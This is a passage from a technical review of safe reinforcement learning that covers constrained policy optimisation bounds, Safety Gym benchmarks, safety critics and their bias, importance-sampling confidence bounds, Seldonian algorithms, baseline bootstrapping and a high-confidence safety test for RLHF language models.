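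$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi'}[C] \ \le\ d + \frac{\sqrt{2\rho}\;\gamma\,\epsilon_C}{(1-\gamma)^2},$$

where $\epsilon_C$ is the largest expected cost advantage, positive or negative, of the new policy's actions in any state. With $\gamma = 0.99$ and $\rho = 0.01$,

$$\frac{\sqrt{0.02}\times 0.99}{0.01^2} \approx 1{,}400 .$$

The worst-case overshoot is therefore 1,400 times $\epsilon_C$. If the new gait adds 0.1 to the expected cost in just one state, the bound allows an overshoot of 140. But with a cost of at most 1 per step, the discounted cost of an episode can't exceed 100 whatever the robot does. For a limit of 25, the bound is useful only if $\epsilon_C$ is below about 0.05.

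The factor's size comes mostly from the squared $1-\gamma$ in its denominator. The new policy's states can drift from the old ones for about $1/(1-\gamma)$ steps, and the resulting errors add up over a similar number of steps. The factor is 13 with a discount of 0.9 and about 141,000 with a discount of 0.999.

### Why CPO is used anyway

Achiam and colleagues also derive an update that keeps the policy within the limit by subtracting the worst-case error from that limit beforehand. They don't use it because its steps would be too small. If $\epsilon_C$ stayed at 0.1, keeping the overshoot below 1 would require a $\rho$ about 20,000 times smaller than 0.01. $\epsilon_C$ actually shrinks as the two policies become more alike, so $\rho$ wouldn't have to be that small, but learning would still be very slow.

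CPO therefore fixes $\rho$, even though the cost may overshoot the limit, and relies on the error usually being far below the worst case. It needs no model of the environment and works with neural networks of any size. A line search shortens each proposed step until the *estimated* cost is within the limit. If no permitted step would achieve that, the algorithm ignores reward and takes a step that only lowers cost. Most of the paper's experiments also include a safety margin, which adds the predicted probability of entering an unsafe state soon to the cost.

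None of this removes sampling error. The bound assumes exact averages, but the algorithm estimates them from one batch of episodes. The line search then checks the new policy on the same batch used to compute it.

In the 2017 experiments, a simulated point, four-legged robot and simple humanoid learned to run in a circle without leaving a safe zone. The first two also learned to collect apples while avoiding bombs. CPO brought the cost to the limit and kept it close to that level, with almost no deviation for the point. Lagrangian training usually ended within the limit but exceeded it by large amounts along the way. In one task, the four-legged robot stayed within the limit until it learned to run, around the 350th update, and then its cost rose faster than the multiplier could. Starting with a high multiplier prevented violations by the point but could also greatly reduce its reward.

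### Safety Gym

Ray, Achiam and Amodei tested CPO on a much wider range of tasks in *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019) and came to the opposite conclusion. Their benchmark, Safety Gym, has 18 constrained environments in which one of three robots has to reach goals, press buttons or push a box while avoiding dangerous zones, fragile vases and moving objects. The layout changes in every episode, so the robot can't memorise a safe route.

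Each algorithm had three training runs per environment, with episodes of 1,000 steps and a cost limit of 25. The table gives averages over all 18 environments, relative to PPO. PPO and TRPO are standard algorithms that ignore cost, and CPO is a constrained version of TRPO.

| Algorithm | Final reward | Final cost above the limit | Average cost over all of training |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
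| TRPO | 1.09 | 1.13 | 1.00 |
| PPO with Lagrange multiplier | 0.24 | 0.03 | 0.25 |
| TRPO with Lagrange multiplier | 0.33 | 0.02 | 0.27 |
| CPO | 0.78 | 0.59 | 0.65 |

CPO removed only about 40% of the excess cost, while the Lagrangian methods removed nearly all of it. CPO did worst with the four-legged robot, where its excess cost was slightly higher than PPO's. The Lagrangian methods kept that robot within the limit or close to it, but it earned almost no reward. OpenAI called the Lagrangian methods "surprisingly better than CPO" in its *Safety Gym* announcement. Achiam, who led the work on CPO, is an author of the benchmark paper.

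Ray and colleagues attribute CPO's failure to approximation errors and infer that these environments are harder than the earlier ones. Sampling error probably contributed. For two of the robots, each update used 30,000 steps, or only 30 full episodes. Hoeffding's inequality gives a margin of 223 for the mean cost of 30 episodes that can each cost up to 1,000, almost nine times the limit. The real error was probably much smaller, but CPO recalculates its penalty from each batch, so a batch that underestimates the cost can lead it to accept a high-cost policy. By contrast, a Lagrange multiplier changes gradually and averages over many batches.

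The comparison wasn't entirely fair to CPO. It left out the penalty for predicted danger, which had almost completely made up for CPO's approximation errors in the 2017 experiments. Ray and colleagues also tuned the algorithms by hand, and they warn that the results may not show any of them at its best. Still, the bound on CPO's overshoot applies with or without the penalty, and in practice it did not keep CPO near the limit.

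CPO is still a standard baseline. *GUARD* (2023) builds on Safety Gym to offer a larger platform for comparing algorithms, and OmniSafe's *On-Policy Algorithms* documentation lists CPO alongside more recent constrained methods. In Tetteh and Fleming's newer tests, described earlier, CPO met the limit on mean cost in a navigation task, but the tail of the cost distribution remained high.

### Training a cost critic

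CPO and the Lyapunov algorithms both depend on a cost critic to choose the next policy. The critic here predicts future cost from a state and an action. If it predicts the probability of failure, an algorithm can also use it to filter individual actions.

Srinivasan, Eysenbach and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to be Safe*, train such a critic, $Q$, on this relation:

$$Q(s,a) = I(s) + \big(1-I(s)\big)\,\gamma\;\mathbb{E}\big[Q(s',a')\big],$$

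where $I(s)$ is 1 if the robot has failed and 0 otherwise, and $s'$ and $a'$ are the next state and action. The critic is a neural network. For each recorded step, training moves its prediction towards the value on the right, which comes from a slightly older copy of the network. News of a failure spreads backwards, since the step before a fall gets a high value first, then the step before that. The critic can thus learn from single steps and doesn't have to wait for whole episodes, but it also learns from its own earlier errors.

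The discount makes distant failures look less likely. With $\gamma = 0.99$, an action that makes a fall certain 200 steps later has a value of 0.13, so a filter that rejects actions with values above 0.2 would allow it.

The SQRL method has two phases. The robot first practises an easier task in a setting where failures do no serious harm, such as a simulator, and trains the critic there. It then learns the real task with the critic as a filter. The policy proposes several actions, and the filter removes those whose predicted risk is above the threshold. If none is left, the robot takes the proposed action with the lowest risk. During practice, the critic learns from episodes in which the filter is already active, because it would otherwise rate a careful action as dangerous when an untrained policy did something reckless afterwards.

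The safety theorem assumes that the critic is exact after practice and that practice covered every state and action the robot will meet in the real task. It also assumes that a safe action always exists and that no action has a tiny but positive chance of immediate failure. Srinivasan and colleagues say that their experiments don't meet these conditions. Even so, a simulated agent that had to get past two lava pits fell into one in 1% of episodes while learning. A four-legged robot that had practised at 0.3 metres a second fell about 5% of the time while learning to run at 0.4, roughly a third as often as one without the critic. A robot hand learning to turn a cube dropped it less than with any other method, but earned less reward than it did with unconstrained learning. All of these figures exclude failures during practice.

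### Why optimisation finds the critic's mistakes

Picking the action with the lowest predicted cost tends to select one whose cost the critic underestimates, even if the critic's predictions are unbiased. Suppose ten actions all have a true expected cost of 5, and the critic's errors are independent and normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The lowest of the ten predictions is about 3.5 on average, which is 1.5 below the true cost. With a hundred actions, the average gap is about 2.5.

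The low value then enters the critic's training. If the target for one step uses the lowest predicted cost at the next step, the error spreads back to earlier states and can grow along the way. Policies that follow the critic's gradient instead of comparing a list of actions also drift towards actions with underestimated costs. Reward worsens the problem, because the algorithm will choose an action with high reward and high cost once its predicted cost is too low.

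Gao, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Controlling Underestimation Bias in Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe Exploration*, measured this bias during training by comparing the critic's predictions for various states with the average cost of 1,000 episodes under the current policy. The predictions were consistently too low, both in CPO and in a Lagrangian method with a more stable way of adjusting the multiplier. Gao and colleagues conclude that underestimation is a main cause of violations during training. Their measurements are stronger evidence that the bias exists than that it causes violations. CPO takes the current policy's total cost from its episodes and uses the critic to compare actions, so an equal error for every action would not change which action looked safest.

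### Conservative Safety Critics

In *Conservative Safety Critics for Exploration*, Bharadhwaj, Kumar and colleagues make the critic overestimate the probability of failure on purpose. They add a term to its training loss:

$$w\Big(\mathbb{E}_{\text{data}}[Q(s,a)] - \mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi}[Q(s,a)]\Big) + \tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{data}}\big[(Q(s,a)-\text{target})^2\big].$$

Minimising the first part raises the predictions for actions the current policy favours and lowers them for actions that are common in the data. If the critic could store a separate value for every state and action, the lowest loss would be at

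$$Q(s,a) = \text{target} + w\left(\frac{\pi(a|s)}{\pi_{\text{data}}(a|s)}-1\right),$$

where $\pi_{\text{data}}(a|s)$ is the share of recorded visits to $s$ in which the agent took $a$.

Suppose the robot took a careful step in 90% of recorded visits to a state and a long step in 10%, but the current policy would choose each half of the time. With $w = 0.1$, the long step's predicted failure probability rises by 0.4 and the careful step's falls by 0.04, so the average over the policy's choices rises by 0.18. The estimate is therefore pessimistic on average but not for every action, and the bias is largest where the policy differs most from its data.

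The algorithm uses the critic both to update the policy and to filter its actions. An action passes the filter only if its predicted failure probability is at most $1-\gamma$ times the difference between the permitted failure rate and the failure rate in the previous batch. With a permitted rate of 3%, an observed rate of 1% and a discount $\gamma$ of 0.99, this threshold is 0.0002. If none of up to 100 proposed actions passes, the agent takes the one with the lowest predicted failure probability.

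The paper's bound on a new policy's failure rate extends CPO's. With a permitted rate of $p_{\max}$,

$$p \ \le\ p_{\max} + \zeta - \frac{\Delta}{1-\gamma} + \frac{\sqrt{2\rho}\;\gamma\,\epsilon_C}{(1-\gamma)^2},$$

where $\zeta$ is the sampling error in the old policy's failure rate and $\Delta$ is the amount by which the critic overestimates the average cost advantage. (The paper has $\zeta$ shrinking in proportion to $1/N$ for $N$ samples. The error of an ordinary average shrinks only with $1/\sqrt N$.) Overestimation can thus cancel CPO's overshoot. But with $\gamma = 0.99$ and $\rho = 0.01$, $\Delta$ would have to be 14 times $\epsilon_C$, the largest expected advantage in any state. A critic that pessimistic would reject most useful changes, so the theorem shows the direction of the effect better than its size.

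Bharadhwaj and colleagues tested the method on five simulated tasks, including steering around traps, pushing a block without knocking it over and walking on four legs. With a permitted failure rate of 3% and four training runs per task, it reduced the failure rate by up to 50% compared with earlier safe exploration methods. Its reward was similar to or higher than that of every alternative, including an unconstrained algorithm. CPO and a method that replaces the pessimistic loss with several critics, as in Eysenbach and colleagues' work, also reached failure rates near zero, but later in training. The comparison with the several-critic method is the most informative, because both methods use a learned safety critic and differ mainly in how they make its estimates pessimistic.

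Stricter limits led to fewer failures but slower learning. Even with a permitted failure rate of zero, the agent still failed quite a few times, mostly early on when the critic was inaccurate. Bharadhwaj and colleagues point out that failures are unavoidable in their setting because the critic receives no information about danger until the agent fails. The average failure rate fell below the permitted level after about 500 episodes.

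### Correcting the bias where costs have occurred

Gao and colleagues' method, MICE, stores recent states in which the agent incurred a cost. In later training, it adds an extra cost to any state that resembles the stored ones, so the critic's cost estimates are pessimistic only near those states. The extra cost is the square root of the summed similarities to the nearest stored states. The similarity between two states at distance $l$ is $0.001/(l^2+0.001)$, which is 1 for identical states and about 0.09 at a distance of 0.1.

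A fixed extra cost could make the agent too cautious, so MICE adjusts the weight of the extra cost. It raises the weight when the critic predicts a lower cost than recent episodes showed, and lowers it when the critic predicts a higher one. The weight also shrinks during training, which Gao and colleagues need for their proof that the critic converges. They report significantly fewer violations than earlier methods at a comparable reward. Like the conservative critic, MICE can't account for a danger the agent has never encountered, because its memory contains only states that have already caused a cost.

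Another correction uses disagreement between critics. A common remedy for overestimating rewards is to train two critics and use the lower prediction. For costs, the higher prediction is the safer choice. *Latent Q-Barrier Shielding for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a filter with four cost critics, whose training targets use the higher prediction of two critics drawn at random. A quarter of the time, the draw picks the same critic twice, which leaves the target unchanged. If the critics' errors were independent and normally distributed, the targets would rise by about 0.4 standard deviations on average.

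The paper presents this as a heuristic that makes underestimation less likely but does not rule it out. It works to the extent that the critics disagree where they are wrong, but critics trained on the same episodes can make the same mistake. If the data contain no falls on wet floors, all four may predict a cost near zero there, so the highest prediction will be near zero too.

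## Testing a candidate on data from earlier policies

A cost critic's predictions come without an error probability. A tester can get a confidence bound from old data by using importance sampling. Most episodes that the current policy has produced could also have come from the candidate, but with a different probability. The tester reweights the recorded episodes to account for this difference, and can then estimate the candidate's average cost without running it.

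### Reweighting old episodes

The probability of an episode depends on both the policy and the environment. Under a policy $\pi$, an episode $\tau$ has the probability

$$\Pr{}_\pi(\tau) = P(s_0)\prod_t \pi(a_t|s_t)\,P(s_{t+1}|s_t,a_t).$$

Dividing the candidate's probability by the old policy's gives the episode's weight. The environment's part is the same in both and cancels, so the tester needs no model of the dynamics:

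$$w(\tau) = \frac{\Pr_{\pi'}(\tau)}{\Pr_{\pi}(\tau)} = \prod_t \frac{\pi'(a_t|s_t)}{\pi(a_t|s_t)} .$$

The candidate's expected cost is then an average over the old policy's episodes:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi'}[C] = \sum_\tau \Pr{}_{\pi'}(\tau)\,C(\tau) = \sum_\tau \Pr{}_{\pi}(\tau)\,w(\tau)\,C(\tau) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}[w\,C].$$

Suppose a robot makes a single decision per episode. The old policy takes a short stride with probability 0.8 and a long one with probability 0.2, while the candidate takes each half of the time. Short strides therefore have a weight of $0.5/0.8 = 0.625$, and long strides have a weight of $0.5/0.2 = 2.5$. In 1,000 recorded episodes, the robot fell in 8 of 800 short strides and 10 of 200 long ones. The old policy's failure rate was 1.8%, and the estimate for the candidate is

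$$\frac{8\times 0.625 + 10\times 2.5}{1000} = 3.0\% .$$

This is the right answer for these data, since half of 1% plus half of 5% is 3%.

The method requires the old policy to have had some chance of taking every action the candidate might take. If it never took a long stride, no weight can make up for the missing data, and the estimate treats those strides as harmless, with no sign of the error. The environment must also stay the same, and someone must have recorded the old policy's action probabilities.

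### How the weights multiply

Weighting makes an average less precise because a few episodes with large weights dominate it. As a rule of thumb, $n$ old episodes give an estimate about as precise as $n/\mathbb{E}[w^2]$ episodes from the candidate itself. In the example, the average squared weight is $0.8\times 0.625^2 + 0.2\times 2.5^2 \approx 1.56$, so the 1,000 old episodes are equivalent to about 640 from the candidate.

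The loss grows exponentially with episode length. If the candidate raised the probability of a long stride from 20% to only about 32.6%, the average squared weight would be 1.1 per step. Over 100 independent steps, it would grow to $1.1^{100} \approx 13{,}800$, so almost 14,000 recorded episodes would provide about as much information as one run of the candidate.

Even the small updates in the previous section can make the average squared weight very large over many steps. A KL divergence of 0.01, which moves a joint command by 14% of its standard deviation, gives an average squared weight of about 1.02 per step. Over the walking robot's 500 steps, this compounds to $e^{10} \approx 22{,}000$. If the standard deviation of the candidate's commands is more than $\sqrt2$ times the old one, the average squared weight is infinite. *Policy Optimization via Importance Sampling* (2018) points out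 that the weights for normally distributed actions have such fat tails that Bernstein bounds are hardly applicable.

The weights always average 1, but in the 100-step example a typical episode has a weight of about 0.02, and rare episodes with huge weights raise the average to 1. A sample without one of these rare episodes underestimates both rewards and costs, which makes the candidate look less rewarding and safer than it is. This happens in most samples, even though the estimate is unbiased.

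### Lower variance and its price

**Per-decision weights** use the fact that later actions cannot affect an earlier cost. The cost at step $t$ needs only the weights of the actions up to that step:

$$\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\sum_t w^i_{0:t}\,c^i_t, \qquad w_{0:t}=\prod_{k=0}^{t}\frac{\pi'(a_k|s_k)}{\pi(a_k|s_k)} .$$

The estimate stays unbiased. If the average squared weight grows by a factor of 1.1 per step, it is 2.6 for a cost at the tenth step but 13,800 at the hundredth, so falls late in an episode remain almost as hard to estimate as before.

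**Self-normalised weighting** divides the weighted sum by the total weight instead of by $n$. The review *Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2020) explains that this introduces bias but can greatly reduce the variance, and that the estimate still converges to the right value. The bias pulls the candidate's estimate towards the old policy's cost. With a single recorded episode, the weight cancels and the estimate is that episode's cost, whatever the candidate would have done. When data are scarce, a dangerous candidate therefore looks more like its safe predecessor.

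**Clipping** replaces any weight above a chosen cap with the cap, which lowers the estimate. In the two-stride example, a cap of 2 lowers the estimated failure rate from 3.0% to 2.5%, so the policy looks safer than it is. Weighting the episodes without a fall avoids this by estimating the success rate instead. There are 792 of these episodes with short strides and 190 with long ones, so the clipped estimate of the success rate is $(792\times 0.625 + 190\times 2)/1000 = 87.5\%$. This gives a failure rate of 12.5%, which is far too high but errs on the side of caution. Estimating the success rate also accounts for actions missing from the data, since they now count as failures.

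**Doubly robust estimates** combine the weights with a learned model. The model predicts a cost $\hat q(s,a)$ for each action, and $\hat v(s)$ is the average of these predictions over the candidate's actions. In the form Niekum gives, the estimate subtracts a correction from the per-decision one:

$$\sum_t \Big[w_{0:t}\,c_t - \big(w_{0:t}\,\hat q(s_t,a_t) - w_{0:t-1}\,\hat v(s_t)\big)\Big].$$

The correction cancels the model's error on average, so even a wrong model adds no bias. Suppose a model correctly predicts falls in 1% of short strides but predicts only 3% for long ones. The model alone would estimate the candidate's failure rate at 2%. The 200 recorded long strides led to four more falls than predicted, which adds $4\times 2.5/1000 = 1\%$ and raises the estimate to the correct 3%. An accurate model reduces the variance because it leaves smaller errors for the weights to multiply.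 In a random environment, however, large weights still multiply whatever the model could not predict.

Thomas and Brunskill's *Data-Efficient Off-Policy Policy Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning* extends this estimator and reports mean squared errors often orders of magnitude smaller than those of earlier methods. A better estimate still needs a confidence bound. Jiang and Li's *Doubly Robust Off-policy Value Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning* (2015) notes that strict bounds are usually too pessimistic in practice, so people use normal approximations, which don't provide the same guarantee.

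### A bound that ignores the largest possible weight

Hoeffding's inequality and the empirical Bernstein bound both depend on the largest value an episode could have, which can be in the billions with importance weights. In *High Confidence Off-Policy Evaluation*, Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh (2015) score each episode between 0 and 1, with higher scores for better results, and look for a lower bound on the candidate's average score. To limit the largest value, they clip the weighted scores, replacing any score above a threshold with the threshold itself. Clipping can only lower the average, so a lower bound on the clipped average is also a lower bound on the true average.

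Let $Y_i$ be the smaller of episode $i$'s weighted score and a cap $c$. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the candidate's expected score is at least

$$\bar Y - \sqrt{\frac{2\hat V\ln(2/\delta)}{n}} - \frac{7c\ln(2/\delta)}{3(n-1)},$$

where $\hat V$ is the sample variance of the $Y_i$. This is the empirical Bernstein bound with the cap in place of the largest possible value. A low cap throws away too much of the score, and a high one widens the margin. Thomas and colleagues choose the cap on a twentieth of the episodes and compute the bound on the rest, because the proof requires a cap that doesn't depend on the data in the bound.

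A tester can use this method to limit cost by scoring each episode as $1 - C/C_{\max}$, where $C_{\max}$ is the largest possible episode cost. A lower bound on this score gives an upper bound on the cost.

They tried the bound on mountain car, a standard task in which an underpowered car has to rock back and forth to get out of a valley. From 100,000 episodes of 20 steps each, the candidate's estimated score was 0.191. The largest weighted score in the data was about 316, but the largest possible one was about 2.5 billion. The bounds at 95% confidence were:

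| Method | Lower bound on the score |
|---|---|
| Clipped scores | 0.154 |
| Anderson's inequality, which uses the largest observed value | 0.055 |
| Empirical Bernstein | −129,703 |
| Hoeffding | −5,831,000 |

Since the score can't be negative, the last two bounds are worthless. Clipping makes the difference, with a best cap of around 100.

A second experiment used a simulator built from a large company's website data, in which a policy chose advertisements over 20 steps. The old policy earned 0.0765 clicks per visitor and the candidate earned 0.086. The method needed 2 million visitors' records to show with 95% confidence that the candidate was better, and its lower bound on the candidate's clicks per visitor was then only 0.077. With 5 million records, the bound was 0.0803. A site with hundreds of thousands of visitors a day would collect this much data in a week or two.

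### Choosing the candidate on separate data

The bound applies to one candidate chosen before the test. If an algorithm tests thousands of policies on the same episodes, one will probably pass by luck. The algorithm in *High Confidence Policy Improvement* (Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh, 2015) therefore uses one part of the data to choose a single candidate and the rest to test it. If the candidate fails, the algorithm returns "no solution found" and the old policy stays in place.

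Using more of the data for the search produces a better candidate but leaves less for the test, which widens the test's margin. Thomas and colleagues use a fifth of the episodes for the search and four fifths for the test. Since the margin shrinks roughly with the square root of the number of test episodes, this split makes it only 12% wider than if the test had all the data. An even split would make it 41% wider, and reversing the proportions would make it more than twice as wide. The tester has to divide the data by whole episodes, because steps from the same episode are not independent.

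A search on so few episodes can overfit, finding a policy that looks excellent on those episodes but fails the test. To address this, Thomas and colleagues use the search data to predict whether each policy would pass the test, and favor those that they predict would. They can also mix the new policy with the old one, choosing the proportions by cross-validation, which repeatedly holds back part of the search data to check the result. A mixture closer to the old policy has smaller weights, so it is easier to certify.

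On mountain car, the algorithm found an improvement with 900 episodes, or 400 with cross-validation. These numbers are much lower than the 2 million for the website, partly because the algorithm could choose a candidate it had enough data to certify. The improvement on the website was also small, and visitors clicked on only about 0.4% of advertisements.

Thomas and colleagues also tried two approximate bounds in place of the strict one. Student's t-test assumes that the sample average is normally distributed. The bootstrap draws new sets of samples from the recorded ones, allowing repeats, to estimate how much the average varies. The bootstrap needed the least data and could certify improvements from as few as 50 episodes. *Bootstrapping with Models* (2016) estimates that it needs about a tenth as much data as strict bounds.

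Neither approximation has a guarantee, but the experiments produced few errors. With an allowed error probability of 5%, the algorithm never accepted a policy worse than the limit on the grid world or the advertising task, and it accepted one in less than 0.6% of cases on mountain car. These rates are for lower bounds on a score, where heavy upper tails tend to make the t-test too cautious. The same tails would make it too lenient for an upper bound on weighted cost. Thomas (2017) clarified in an erratum that the 5% applies to each proposal separately, so the total error probability over $k$ proposals can reach $k$ times 5%.

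### Seldonian algorithms

Thomas, Castro da Silva and colleagues (2019), in *Preventing undesirable behavior of intelligent machines*, turned this procedure into a general framework. They call an algorithm Seldonian, after a fictional character, if it satisfies

$$\Pr\big(g(\text{alg}(D)) \le 0\big) \ge 1-\delta ,$$

where $D$ is the data, $\text{alg}(D)$ is the solution the algorithm returns and $g$ measures undesirable behaviour. For a cost limit, $g$ is the expected cost minus $d$. The user chooses $g$ and $\delta$, and the designer of the algorithm has to make sure that the condition holds. "No solution found" counts as safe by definition.

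The probability refers to the whole procedure. An algorithm that returns "no solution found" 96% of the time and a dangerous policy the other 4% satisfies the condition for $\delta = 0.05$, although every policy it returns is dangerous.

The reinforcement learning experiment simulated a person with type 1 diabetes. The policy decided how much insulin to inject before a meal, and each episode was one day. Too much insulin causes low blood sugar, which can lead to confusion, coma or death. The constraint was that a new policy must not make low blood sugar more prevalent than it was under the initial policy.

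An ordinary algorithm that used importance sampling and returned the policy with the best estimate often broke this constraint, even though its reward penalised low blood sugar. The Seldonian algorithm never broke it in 200 trials, which puts its violation rate below 1.5% at 95% confidence. It needed one to five months of data to find an improvement. So little data was probably enough because a day has only a few meals, which makes each weight a product of a few factors instead of hundreds. However, the constraint is relative to the initial treatment, so a patient whose initial treatment is dangerous could stay in danger.

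### Keeping the old policy where data are thin

A test at the end can only accept or reject a candidate, but the candidate can also be built to differ from the old policy only where there are enough data to justify the change. Laroche, Trichelair and Tachet des Combes (2017), in *Safe Policy Improvement with Baseline Bootstrapping*, do this by counting how often each action appears in the data for each state. If the count is below a threshold $N$, the new policy copies the old policy's probability for that action in that state. The remaining probability goes to the action that looks best in a model fitted to the data, among those with counts of at least $N$.

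Suppose the old policy, in some state, took a careful step 70% of the time, a long step 25% and a jump 5%, and the data contain 100 visits to that state. With a threshold of 20, the five recorded jumps are too few to judge. The new policy therefore keeps jumping 5% of the time, even if all five jumps went very well or all five ended in a fall. The other 95% of the time, it takes whichever step looks better in the data. A variant may lower the probability of a rarely tested action but not raise it. It usually did better in the experiments, but it has no proof of safety.

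For the main version, Laroche and colleagues prove that with probability at least $1-\delta$, the new policy's expected return is at most $\zeta$ below the old one's, where

$$\zeta = \frac{4V_{\max}}{1-\gamma}\sqrt{\frac{2}{N}\ln\frac{2SA\,2^{S}}{\delta}} \;-\; \text{predicted improvement}.$$

$V_{\max}$ is the largest possible return, and $S$ and $A$ are the numbers of states and actions. One of their experiments used a 25-square grid with four actions, a discount of 0.95 and returns between 0 and 1. With $N = 20$ and $\delta = 0.05$, the first term is about 128, so the theorem guarantees nothing. Reducing the term to 0.1 would take 33 million visits to each action the policy is free to change.

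Baseline bootstrapping worked much better than its theorem would lead one to expect. Laroche and colleagues repeated the grid experiment 100,000 times with random datasets and looked at the worst 1% of the resulting policies. Ordinary learning improved on the old policy on average, but its worst policies were catastrophic, even with large datasets, because some actions appeared only once or twice in the data and the algorithm relied on lucky results from them. Baseline bootstrapping with $N = 20$ was safe and came close to the best possible policy on large datasets.

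In a simulated helicopter task with continuous states, they replaced the counts with a measure of how many similar states the data contain. Ordinary deep learning made the policy worse on average, but bootstrapping improved it. With a threshold of at least 8, bootstrapping also improved the worst tenth of runs.

Laroche and colleagues note that the data needed for importance sampling grows exponentially with the length of the task, while their own bound on the loss grows only in proportion to $1/(1-\gamma)$. But importance sampling needs no model, so its guarantees also hold with infinitely many states.

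Later work removes some of the restrictions. In *Safe Policy Improvement with Soft Baseline Bootstrapping*, Nadjahi, Laroche and Tachet des Combes (2019) replace the threshold with a limit on change that tightens as uncertainty grows. When people made the earlier decisions, as in medicine or farming, nobody knows the old policy's exact action probabilities. Simão, Laroche and Tachet des Combes (2019) estimate them from the data in *Safe Policy Improvement with an Estimated Baseline Policy* and still prove a guarantee. In *Safe Online and Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Simão (2023) reduces the data needed by orders of magnitude in problems where each state variable depends on only a few others.

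All of these methods compare the new policy's reward with the old policy's, so a policy that improves reward could still have a higher cost. *Seldonian Reinforcement Learning for Ad Hoc Teamwork* (2025) describes an extension by Satija and colleagues that guarantees the new policy is at least as good as the old one on every objective, and cost can be one of those objectives.

*Conformal Policy Control* (Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues, 2026) also restricts the policy, but by capping the likelihood ratio in the policy itself, so the agent takes actions whose ratio exceeds the cap less often. Clipping the weights only in the estimate would bias it, because the candidate would still take those actions as often as before. With a cap near zero, the agent behaves almost like the old policy, and with a very large cap it behaves like the candidate. The algorithm starts with a low cap and raises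 it as long as a cautious estimate of the risk stays within the permitted level. Choosing the highest cap that looks safe would favour policies whose risk the data understate, and the proof accounts for this under an assumption about how stable the choice is. The guarantee limits the expected loss averaged over possible datasets, so it has no separate error probability $\delta$, and an unlucky dataset can still lead to a policy that exceeds the limit.

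### A safety test for language models

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues, 2025) applies the Seldonian procedure to language models. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of answers to the same prompt, a reward model learns to predict their preferences, and the language model is then trained to write answers that the reward model scores highly. Chittepu and colleagues train a second model on judgments of which answer is more harmful, and use its output as the cost. An episode is a single prompt and answer.

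The HC-RLHF method trains the language model to earn high reward while keeping an inflated estimate of the mean cost within a limit. The inflation makes the model more likely to pass the test that follows. The test uses prompts kept out of training and computes an upper bound on the mean cost with Student's t-test at 90% confidence. If the bound is above the limit, the algorithm returns "no solution found". The test needs no importance weights, because the candidate can write answers to the test prompts without anyone acting on them. It can therefore use a small share of the data, such as 4,000 samples in an experiment that used 72,000 for training.

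To check the error probability, the researchers trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters 30 times, each time on 1,000 samples with a cost limit of 0. Every model passed the test and was within the limit on a large separate dataset. Thirty successes put the failure rate below 9.5% at 95% confidence, just inside the permitted 10%. But the trials resampled the same data, so they were not fully independent. And since no candidate was unsafe, the experiment doesn't show that the test would reject an unsafe one.

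A second experiment compared HC-RLHF with Safe RLHF, an earlier method that has the same kind of constraint but no test or inflated cost. Both methods produced models within the limit when it was 0, −4 or −7. Only HC-RLHF did at −9 and −12, though each setting was run only once. A separate language model judged HC-RLHF's answers to 100 new prompts less harmful in 46 cases and more harmful in 29, with 25 ties.

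The test certifies the average output of the cost model, which is a weaker claim than that the language model is harmless. Many mild answers can offset a few very harmful ones, and the cost model may misjudge some answers altogether. The limit of 0 also has no fixed meaning. The cost model learns only from comparisons, through

$$\Pr(y^+ \text{ more harmful than } y^-) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(C(y^+)-C(y^-))}} ,$$

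which depends only on the difference between two costs. Adding 5 to every cost would fit the human judgments equally well and could turn a pass into a failure. Safe RLHF adds terms to the training that push harmful answers' costs up and harmless ones' down, but Chittepu and colleagues leave these out. A limit relative to the old model's mean cost would avoid the problem, since the constant would cancel.

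The guarantee also assumes that prompts after release come from the same distribution as the test prompts. Chittepu and colleagues point out that users may rephrase harmful requests to avoid detection, so prompts that were rare in the test can become common.

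## Repeating the test throughout training

The 5% error probability in Thomas and colleagues' tests applies to each proposed policy separately, and a training run may propose a thousand. If every one fails in exactly 1% of episodes, the rate that the 299-episode zero-failure test is meant to rule out, each passes with probability $0.99^{299} \approx 0.05$, so about 50 of the thousand pass. After 14 such policies, the chance that at least one has passed is above one half.

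Most unsafe policies that pass the test are only slightly over the limit. If all thousand policies failed in 2% of episodes, two or three would pass, but at 5% almost certainly none would. Repeating the test is therefore most likely to let an unsafe policy through when the policies are just over the limit, and algorithms that maximise reward under a constraint tend to produce policies close to it.

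### Dividing the error probability

The probability that at least one of several errors occurs is never more than the sum of their probabilities, even if the errors are related. A tester can therefore keep the error probability of a whole run below $\delta$ by giving each test a share of it. With 1,000 equal shares of 0.05, each test has an error probability of 0.00005 and needs

$$n \ge \frac{\ln 0.00005}{\ln 0.99}, \qquad\text{or } 986 \text{ episodes}$$

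instead of 299. The longer test also rejects more safe policies. A policy with a failure rate of 0.1% passes 299 episodes 74% of the time, but 986 episodes only 37% of the time, unless the tester extends the test further and allows some failures.

Equal shares work when the number of tests is known in advance. Otherwise, test $k$ can have the share $6\delta/(\pi^2k^2)$. Since $1 + \tfrac14 + \tfrac19 + \dots = \pi^2/6$, the shares never add up to more than $\delta$, however long training lasts.

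| Test | Error probability | Episodes without a failure |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.03 | 348 |
| 10 | 0.0003 | 806 |
| 100 | 0.000003 | 1,265 |
| 1,000 | 0.00000003 | 1,723 |

A thousand tests on this schedule take about 1.5 million episodes, compared with 986,000 for equal shares. But if training stops after fewer than about 60 tests, the schedule takes fewer episodes. *Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates* (2026) divides an error probability in a similar way over an unlimited sequence of changes that an AI agent makes to itself.

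A tester can also reuse the share of $\delta$ assigned to any candidate that passes. The error to prevent is accepting an unsafe policy. Every candidate accepted before the first such error was safe, so only the shares of the rejected candidates and the current one count toward the limit of $\delta$. In the schedule above, $k$ can therefore be one plus the number of *rejections* so far.

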